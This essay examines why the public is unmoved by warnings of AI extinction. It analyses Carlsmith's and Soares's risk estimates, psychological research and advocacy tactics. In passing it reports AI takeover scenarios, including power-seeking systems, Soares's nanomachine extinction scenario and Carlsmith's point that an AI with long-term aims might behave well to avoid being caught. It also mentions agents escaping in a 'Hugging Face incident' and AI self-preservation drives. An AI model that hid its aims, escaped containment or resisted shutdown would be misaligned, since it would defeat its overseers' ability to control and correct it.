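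In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. The marchers' concerns ranged from extinction to art and jobs, but they all wanted AI development to slow down. Attendance peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The wider range of concerns may have increased turnout, but so may the involvement of an Extinction Rebellion co-founder who knew how to organise a march.

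An experiment could test the effect of a message's opening separately from the effect of its demand. Researchers could give people a leaflet that starts with either jobs or extinction, and ask them to sign a petition for either safety testing or a ban on superintelligence. Inviting the same people to a meeting about superintelligence six months later would show whether those whose leaflet started with jobs were willing to attend.

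## What makes the claim hard to accept?

People who work on existential risk from AI disagree about whether the public finds it hard to understand. Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that she could not remember ever having trouble discussing it with strangers. A make-up artist gave her a long rant about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed excitedly and showed her the copy of *Homo Deus* on his front seat. Grace suspected that most of the sceptics who could not be persuaded belonged to intellectual circles close to the people who worry about AI.

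In the comments on LessWrong, Andrew Critch agreed with her. He had left MIRI for academia in about 2017, and had since tried the argument on Uber drivers, academics and people he met at public events. He thought one sentence covered the whole argument: anything cleverer than people could outwit and harm them. He found it strange that anyone thought this took much explaining.

Another commenter granted that the simple argument was easy to understand, and said it accounted for much of their own concern. But people who hear it often object that nothing like this will happen in their lifetimes, that an intelligence far above ours is impossible, that software can't affect the physical world, or that engineers will find a way to make it safe. Answering these objections takes stranger and less intuitive arguments. The commenter added that it is also remarkably easy to convince people that aliens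 visit Earth, so people's agreement with an argument does not show that they have understood it.

Critch and his critic may both be right, because they are describing different stages of a conversation. Polls support Critch to the extent that many people say they are concerned when somebody raises the subject. But a driver who agrees with him has not said how likely he thinks the disaster is, or what he would give up to prevent it. The driver also loses nothing by agreeing, and has a reason to agree because Uber passengers rate their drivers.

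### One sentence or six premises

The argument becomes much longer when someone tries to answer the objections, as Carlsmith (2021) shows in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out. He divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

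| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
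| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith considers none of the premises far-fetched, but multiplying their probabilities gives only about 5 per cent. Somebody slightly more sceptical than him about each premise would be much more sceptical about the conclusion. Subtracting ten percentage points from each probability lowers the result to 1.6 per cent, and adding ten to each (or five to the last, which can't exceed 100 per cent) raises it to nearly 13 per cent. Carlsmith found that his own central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood.

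An advocate who wins one part of the argument may therefore still leave a person's overall estimate low. Joan, the bus dispatcher, reached her 1.8 per cent by multiplying guesses of 20, 30 and 30 per cent. If an advocate persuaded her that superintelligence had a 60 per cent chance of arriving in her lifetime, instead of 20, her total would rise to only 5.4 per cent. To bring it above half, the advocate would have to raise all three guesses to about 80 per cent. This could explain the small average shifts in experiments with short texts, even if no participant had any psychological resistance to the message.

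Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Carlsmith's figure is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) used a shorter version of the argument with three premises: that people can build such systems, that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent.

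Carlsmith and Soares differ most over whether dangerous systems would succeed in disempowering humanity. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps treaties, which might be enough to prevent it. Soares expects a system able to design nanomachines that spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once, leaving no time for a response. Soares's estimate is so high because of this scenario, which a stranger is least likely to believe.

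The other objection is to using a chain of premises at all. Carlsmith acknowledged that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the total whatever the truth is. His figure is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without one of his premises being true. He would have added a percentage point or two to account for this, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

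*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model of catastrophe, which requires six conditions to hold together, with a later essay by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. In Soares's model, adding conditions raises the probability of catastrophe instead of lowering it. Six independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance, give a total of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. But the routes are not independent, since all of them require somebody to build very powerful AI, and a good safety technique might block several at once. The more the routes overlap, the closer the total comes to 5 per cent.

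People seem to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 per cent red to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The seven draws had a 48 per cent chance of winning, and the single draw had a 50 per cent chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which had a 52 per cent chance. If people judge AI in the same way, they will find one detailed story of disaster too convincing and a list of possible routes to disaster not convincing enough. That would make Soares's argument harder to get across than Carlsmith's, even if Soares's is better.

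### Thoughts of death

Some explanations of why the claim is hard to accept have more to do with psychology than with the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that people avoid reminders of their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people anxious, and that people protect themselves by clinging to the beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. If this is right, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and immediately give them a motive to dismiss the warning.

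In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death afterwards showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment in seventeen laboratories with about 1,550 participants and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratories. Defenders of the original finding replied that the effect returns if one counts only the laboratories that kept to the project's original plan. Even if they are right, the experiment measured a kind of patriotism, so it gives little support to the claim that people reject warnings about AI because the warnings mention death.

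Research on frightening messages is more relevant, and mostly counts against the theory. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of about 27,000 people and found that appeals to fear, many of them about health, generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. They worked better when they included advice on what to do. But people do sometimes avoid news about a fatal threat. For example, most people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, decline a test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Perhaps people turn away from death mainly when they can do nothing about it. If so, advocates should worry less about the word "extinction" than about having nothing useful for listeners to do.

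People will think about extinction when a researcher asks them to, but not in the way philosophers do. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most thought humanity should prevent its own extinction. The researchers also asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter of the Americans thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was worse than the difference between the first and second. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, nearly half thought so. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and give little thought to the lost future.

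Many people don't share the moral view that extinction is far worse than any other disaster because it prevents countless future lives, so advocates who rely on it are harder to agree with. But this disagreement can't explain much of the public's indifference. Even to people who reject that view, a disaster that killed 80 per cent of humanity would be reason enough to put AI above the price of housing.

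### A danger without precedent

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. They cite the self-reference effect, which is mainly a finding that people remember a word better after considering whether it describes them. This does not show that people are slower to believe in a danger they have never experienced. In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, stories that made a problem feel closer changed opinions about satellites but hardly changed opinions about science funding.

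An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983, although no one had lived through a full nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public. They reply in a footnote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what such weapons do, and that many millions of people had experienced the devastation of the Second World War.

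This reply is only partly convincing. The median American in 1983 was about 31, so more than half the country had no memory of the war, and nobody had firebombed an American city. The reply also doesn't address the claim that people shut out reminders that they will die. If they do, a film in which Kansas City is incinerated should have repelled them however much they knew about Hiroshima.

It is less clear that the film changed many minds. William Adams and colleagues surveyed people shortly before and after the broadcast and found very little change in opinion. The film's effect on Ronald Reagan may have mattered more. He saw it before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a major arms-control treaty, though for many other reasons as well. The film is therefore good evidence that people will watch a television drama about their own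 destruction, but much weaker evidence that watching it changes their minds.

### Exponential growth

A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years. Someone who sees it double in the first year and expects it to grow by the same amount each year will predict that it becomes only 11 times as large. Trippenbach and colleagues think mistakes like this make rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, especially in scenarios where AI speeds up the development of better AI.

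People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is well established. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 in five steps and asked them to continue it for another five. The correct answer was above 20,000, and about two-thirds of people gave less than a tenth of that. In the spring of 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how quickly coronavirus cases were multiplying, and that correcting the mistake made them more supportive of social distancing. So the bias can affect opinions about policy, and an advocate can probably reduce it with a short explanation.

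It is doubtful how much difficulty understanding exponential growth matters for AI, though. Epidemiologists had case counts that everyone could see doubling, whereas experts disagree about whether AI progress will keep accelerating and how to measure it. Some experts in Field's survey rejected the extrapolation. One complained that the passage they had read naively projected a trend from a set of data points, and said, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The same expert pointed out that Moore's law, continued for long enough, would give us transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. This expert understands exponential growth, even if they are wrong about AI.

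The argument for existential risk doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Carlsmith deliberately put less weight on such a jump than some earlier writers did, and allowed nearly fifty years for his scenario. A slower version should be easier to believe, but it also makes the danger seem further away, which many people take as a reason to ignore it for now.

### Science fiction

Almost everyone has seen a film in which machines turn on their makers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that films such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* give people something familiar to compare the danger with, but they worry that these films also lead people to associate an AI takeover with charismatic heroes and killer robots.

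There is little evidence that science fiction weakens concern. In a 2018 study of American opinion, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Perhaps people who already disliked killer robots were keener on the films, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hollywood simply makes the danger seem laughable. Participants in Engagious's tests brought up *The Terminator* unprompted and still took the warning seriously.

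The association with films may do more harm among educated people who do not want to look foolish. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that AGI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Advocates' arguments require only that people be in a system's way, not that the system be conscious or hate them. This expert seems to have rejected a film plot and assumed it was the advocates' argument. Lawson's near-blush suggests a different problem, since he understood the argument but was embarrassed to repeat it. A clearer explanation would help the expert but not Lawson, who would probably need to hear respectable people make the argument first.

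### Doubts about what AI can do

A PauseAI volunteer who regularly talks to students and passers-by most often heard the objection that AI wouldn't be very powerful. The second most common was that nobody could do anything about it. Arguments about losing control of superintelligence assume that AI can become extremely capable, so someone who thinks a chatbot is a slightly better search engine has no reason to listen to the rest of the argument.

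Some writers call this denial. The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg has compared it to the first of the five stages of grief. Mind Matters (2026), a website sceptical of grand claims about AI, objected that he treats doubt as a psychological coping mechanism and does not name anyone in denial. The objection is fair. Fear may lead some people to doubt AI, but their doubts could still be correct, and a sceptic could equally say that worried people secretly enjoy the idea of an apocalypse.

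The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, claims that AI denial is now a problem of the left, as climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago. He may be right about some intellectuals and politicians, but probably not about the American public, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction.

Doubts about capability only partly explain the public's scepticism. In Ipsos's October poll, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. So at least nearly a third of Americans must think AI could be powerful enough to replace many workers without seeing a high risk of extinction. Their doubts must concern some later step in the argument, such as whether AI would have aims of its own.

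Convincing people that AI is powerful can also backfire. The commenter who replied to Critch thought people grasp AI's importance more easily than its danger, and mentioned OpenAI, whose founders worried about AI and responded by starting a company to build it.

### What experts disagree about

Ordinary people might also hesitate because experts disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, has put it below 1 per cent. Such disagreement may matter, because a 2014 experiment by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a small amount of scientific dissent lowered Americans' support for environmental policies.

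Field's survey of 111 experts shows that experts can disagree about the risk and still agree that it should be taken seriously. Seventy-seven per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. If nearly everyone answered both questions, about a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still be serious enough to act on.

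The experts' opinions tended to cluster. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that we could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and took catastrophe more seriously. Each expert read a short passage, either a warning or an ordinary news article about AI, but Field found no clear evidence that any of the passages changed opinions.

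If the public's opinions are bundled too, this might help explain why a few people change their estimates a lot after hearing an argument while most do not change them at all. Joan might treat her three guesses as separate questions, but someone who stops thinking of AI as a tool may raise several at once, and raising all three from 30 to 60 per cent multiplies the overall estimate by eight. Someone who still thinks of AI as a tool can accept every fact in the article without raising any of their guesses.

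Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Still, the more familiar experts were only slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23, which would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers). Slightly over half of all the experts expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, so a good number must have expected this without knowing the term well.

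The survey is small and predates the AI systems and incidents of 2026, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. AI Impacts' surveys are much larger. Its late 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. Field reports that roughly 40 per cent of them gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance.

Even these researchers do not seem to have had firm estimates. Asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, one group gave a median of 5 per cent. A different group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second possibility is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. The wording apparently doubled the answer, much as it does in polls of the public. Expertise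 in building AI is also of only limited help in predicting what happens to civilisation afterwards.

### Is the public right to be unconvinced?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent case against the alarm. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because companies and institutions take that long to reorganise around a new tool, and people will therefore have time to adapt. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little harm if people limit what it can access, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down. They add that a company would be foolish to give an important job to a system that had not proved reliable in smaller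 ones.

In Carlsmith's terms, this is mainly an objection to the premises that AI systems will seek power in harmful ways and that this will grow into a global disaster. Carlsmith was already fairly sympathetic, since he thought humanity had a 60 per cent chance of keeping control even after a trillion dollars of damage. He answers the point about reliability by arguing that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years because getting caught would set back those aims, so a good record would not prove much. He also expects less careful companies to take risks and put pressure on the rest to follow.

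Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident, which happened a year after the essay appeared. The agents' escape is a bad sign for a strategy based on limiting access, but people noticed and contained them, and nobody died.

Other critics question the theory behind the argument. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. If he is right, the claim that AI would seek power loses some of its formal support, but it could still be true, and most people who worry about it have never relied on a theorem. Few of those who don't worry have heard of the theorems, so this criticism can't explain the public's doubts, though it might show that they are reasonable.

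Carlsmith had doubts about his own scenario. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried. The public has even more reason to be suspicious, because they can't easily check the argument and can see that the people making it have built careers around it.

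It is therefore reasonable to doubt Soares's view that AI will probably kill everyone, and most AI researchers in the large surveys doubt it too. The view that the risk is too small to bother with is harder to defend, since the median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is five times the threshold Barten proposed. Somebody who thinks such figures are worthless can't use them to show that the risk is low, although they might still prefer to spend their time and money on problems they understand better.

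Much of the public does not seem to think the risk is tiny. The median American's estimate in Rethink Priorities' earlier survey was around 15 per cent, about three times the typical researcher's figure. Many people had probably never considered the question before, but if their answers reflect what they believe, at least half of Americans already think the risk is higher than most of the people who build AI do. An advocate who wants them to care more therefore has to do something other than raise their estimates.

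## Have advocates made the case badly?

Advocates often blame one another for the public's indifference, but their complaints contradict each other. Some say their colleagues are too embarrassed to state their beliefs, while others say their colleagues state them with far too much certainty. They also disagree about which audience to address and who should speak. If any of these complaints is right, the same claim should persuade noticeably more people when other advocates make it.

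### Too timid

Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

Some of his evidence comes from a dinner with an elected official, at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had underestimated how worried the official was, but because the official already believed in the danger, the story doesn't show that bluntness persuades anyone.

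Soares also cites the praise that he and Yudkowsky collected before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Well-known people they reached through friends of friends mostly responded well too. Few of the famous strangers they wrote to replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Soares acknowledges these gaps, which matter because someone who found the book absurd would probably have kept quiet.

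Soares's sharpest disagreement is with a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California bill that Soares says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to say that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that the bill was too mild, because politicians could tell that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for an annual report. He admits that the veto fits both views. He also recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate, though he allows that this may be hindsight.

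Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the companies and investors who lobbied against the bill would hardly have liked a stronger one. He thinks politicians have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable. He also disliked the advice to treat the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and won't feel free to ask why anyone believes it.

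Soares answered that by courage he means what people say, rather than their tone. He approves of telling someone that AI is "your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believes it. He disapproves when someone who thinks the danger is large says that even a small chance deserves attention, or talks about terrorists with bioweapons instead. Following his advice changes both the claim and its delivery, so it is hard to tell which gets results. His advice also conflicts with the message tests in which messages about extinction motivated people least, although those tests showed short texts to the public, while Soares's experience comes largely from conversations with officials.

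A PauseAI organiser who joined the discussion had tried leading with other issues. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The PauseAI organiser now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. This supports Soares somewhat, but the evidence comes from one organisation and mostly concerns one grievance, and many artists may have wanted payment for their work rather than a pause.

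### Too sure of themselves

The blogger Dynomight published a warning that ultrasonic humidifiers fill the air with harmful particles, and got some very hostile reactions. By his own account, he had more or less tackled the reader and screamed citations. He then rewrote the piece to concede that the humidifiers don't always produce particles and that the particles may not be harmful, before saying that published research made the danger worth thinking about. The hostility disappeared, although most of the content was the same.

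His experience suggests that a few concessions can get people to consider an argument, but it doesn't show that more readers got rid of their humidifiers. An engineer reports a similar response when discussing AI safety with colleagues. The engineer starts with the failures of present systems, leaves catastrophe until late in the conversation, and brings up the reasons people give for not worrying, which listeners often rebut themselves. Someone else who had used this approach agreed that people accept the argument, but said that only those already involved in effective altruism had changed what they did.

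Research on advice suggests that Soares and his critics may both be partly right. In 11 studies published in 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons gave about 4,800 people advice about uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range, and when they had to choose, they tended to prefer them to advisers who claimed certainty. If this holds for AI, an advocate can say there is a one-in-four chance of disaster without losing authority, as long as they say it clearly.

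Caveats can also make a danger sound negligible. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that people constantly hear that they should care about some unlikely event because its consequences would be enormous, and have learned to ignore such claims.

Advocates also disagree about how harshly to speak of the people who build AI. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, argued in the same discussion that nobody will believe AI companies are endangering everyone's children if advocates won't call the people responsible evil. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that such talk did not make him want to engage with the people using it, especially when they made comparisons with Nazis. Miller may be right about the public and Barak about engineers. The Social Change Lab's trial linked anger to action among the British public, but advocates who make the public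 angry may lose the engineers' cooperation.

Harsh language can also damage advocates' reputations. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, Transformer reports.

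### Talking to the wrong people

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argues that advocates have spent too long on people who have already made up their minds. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people new beliefs or changes old ones, from framing, which changes how much weight they put on beliefs they already have. He argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, while framing works better on people who know a lot. He also thinks persuasion is most likely to work the first time, because people learn enough from a failed attempt to resist the next one.

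By early 2025, AI researchers, American policymakers and people who argue about AI online had all heard the case. Ruthenis thought that only a catastrophe that killed millions would persuade those who had rejected the case. The general public had not heard it, and many people assumed that programmers write an AI's behaviour by hand and fully understand it. He suggested reaching them through comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts. He also liked the idea of someone running for president in 2028 on AI risk, without expecting to win, to make the other candidates discuss it.

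The Harvard event, where newcomers' estimates rose most, fits what Ruthenis says about persuasion. But he may have given up on the experts too early. Someone replied to his post that AI researchers change their minds all the time, because each new generation of systems gives them fresh evidence. Some politicians have been reachable too, such as Bernie Sanders, who went to MIRI's offices in February 2026 to talk to Soares and Yudkowsky.

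Barten thought Ruthenis was too negative about online publicity, since some interviews and posts about the risk have had millions of views. He agreed that the public was a huge opportunity. He said that a leading professor on a channel people trust seemed to work best, and that longer items seemed to have more effect. His organisation's small tests support this only weakly, because the items differed in many ways besides the speaker.

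Another reader doubted that the public would be as receptive as Ruthenis hoped. Suppose Joan's manager at the bus depot hears that AI raised some consultants' productivity by 40 per cent, so he buys her a ChatGPT subscription and raises her targets by the same amount. The tool doesn't work well for her job, and she gets the blame. She is now sick of AI, which ought to help an advocate, but one who starts by telling her how fast AI is improving will sound like her manager.

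Some later writers would prioritize policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from July 2026, argues that the people who shape and enforce AI policy mostly don't believe the problem exists. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, thinks most policymakers, like most of the public, have never heard the case, so better persuasion is irrelevant.

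### The wrong people talking

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's reporter described them as mostly men and nearly all white. One of their signs read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", referring to the chips that run AI. A year earlier, Ruthenis had worried that protests like this would make people harder to persuade later if they first heard about the risk from a group they considered cranks. A defender of the protests answered that big protests always grow out of small ones. Other commenters remembered campaigns that had started large, such as the one against a new railway station in Stuttgart, though it could draw on decades of environmental protest in the region.

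Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that most people outside Washington and Silicon Valley respond to the movement with "Who are you guys?" Sherman wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities, and thinks it is more important to tell them that they can make a difference than that superintelligence is bad. Some people within the field are critical too. In a survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts said the field's main mistakes were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. One supporter of the cause counted nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words each.

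Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building any popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could ruin both. He also expects that a movement trying to satisfy everyone would end up dropping the issue of extinction. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the people who take part will decide what it contains.

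Using new speakers may not change the message. One programme paid little attention to what its dozens of online creators said, and told them they did not have to post about AI at all. Many still ended up warning that AI will kill us, and one of the resulting protest posters read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

The speaker does matter, at least for a while. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but named different sources. Some students were told that an article on whether nuclear submarines were feasible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the topics, a net 23 per cent of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 per cent when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because the students remembered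 the argument better than who had made it. An eminent scientist might therefore be most useful to a campaign that asks people to act immediately.

### The test of a blunt book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a very blunt warning, and it succeeded by the usual standards. Its publisher lists the book, released on 16 September 2025, as an instant *New York Times* bestseller. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admired it, reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it reached eighth place in non-fiction on Apple Books. Readers rated it 4.8 out of five on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, though few people buy a book like this unless the subject interests them.

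Reviewers disagreed about almost everything, including the prose. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* thought it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent. Kelsey Piper thought the first half was weaker, whereas Timothy Lee, who rejects the central argument, liked the opening chapters best. In a review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Piper insisted that all that mattered was whether the book was right.

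The objections to the book's certainty are the most useful, because several came from people who accept much of its case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, called the book deeply flawed. But he agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably behave in ways compatible with human interests, that superintelligence might come relatively soon and could be dangerous, and that governments should be more concerned. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, also thought the book overconfident but considered it a "much-needed missing piece". Even Mowshowitz thinks it is too confident. A more cautious book might have won Marcus's endorsement but reached far fewer readers.

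Soares had hoped the book would help get politicians, journalists and people's neighbours to take the danger of extinction seriously by the end of 2025. No study has isolated its effect on public opinion, and an ordinary poll could hardly detect one, because if half a million Americans had read it, they would make up only about one adult in 500. The closest available measurement is the survey at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event, but the audience there was already worried. AI still ranked low among American voters' concerns in June 2026, so the book had not made it a public priority. It may have had more effect on politicians, but when Soares wrote his essay, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public.

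### How much difference does a good persuader make?

The best evidence on skill comes from conversations about subjects other than AI risk. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) had people chat by text about British policy issues with persuaders of very different ability. They measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

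| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The best human group, the debaters, was about twice as persuasive as people with no special training, which suggests that the message isn't all that matters. But the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, prepared for days, and picked the positions they expected to argue best. A campaign that replaced every untrained volunteer with someone like this could hope to double its effect, but most people's opinions would still be roughly where they were.

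Within each group, people did about equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation between individuals at about 0.7 points. Training also had little effect. The returning debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them where the AI would have answered differently. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain of one point could easily have been due to chance.

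The AI's advantage seems to have come from giving more information. It wrote nearly 300 words per message, while the debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Words that express conviction, such as "absolutely", didn't explain its lead, and the AI used fewer of them than the humans. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This is mild evidence against the idea that advocates mainly need more conviction or warmth, although a typed message can't convey the embarrassment that Soares thinks listeners pick up on.

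The persuader mattered more when the aim was to get people to act. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so a better script may account for some of the gap. Advocates for AI safety would find that script hard to copy, because nobody can say how much one signature reduces the risk of extinction.

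Most of these gains did not last. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the human persuaders' effect on opinion had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Even a very skilled advocate may have to repeat the conversation.

### What honesty rules out

*How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* is a guide to one-to-one conversations, and its main advice is to listen for the particular fact the other person is missing. It also argues that honesty is a tactical advantage, because AI companies have more money to spend on misleading arguments and would win if both sides used them. On this view, advocates can win only if the truth is on their side and they stick to it.

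That may be right over a long campaign, but it is doubtful in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. People who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. An honest advocate may therefore win fewer converts at first. Honesty helps later, if somebody checks. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it.

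Some supporters of the book wanted the whole AI safety community to help raise the alarm and save the qualifications until the subject was front-page news. Advocates who agree with Soares can honestly follow this advice, but many don't agree with him. One commenter on his essay, arguing from a risk of about 25 per cent, said they couldn't honestly say that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. Advocates who share this view can still speak plainly, but they have to make a different claim.

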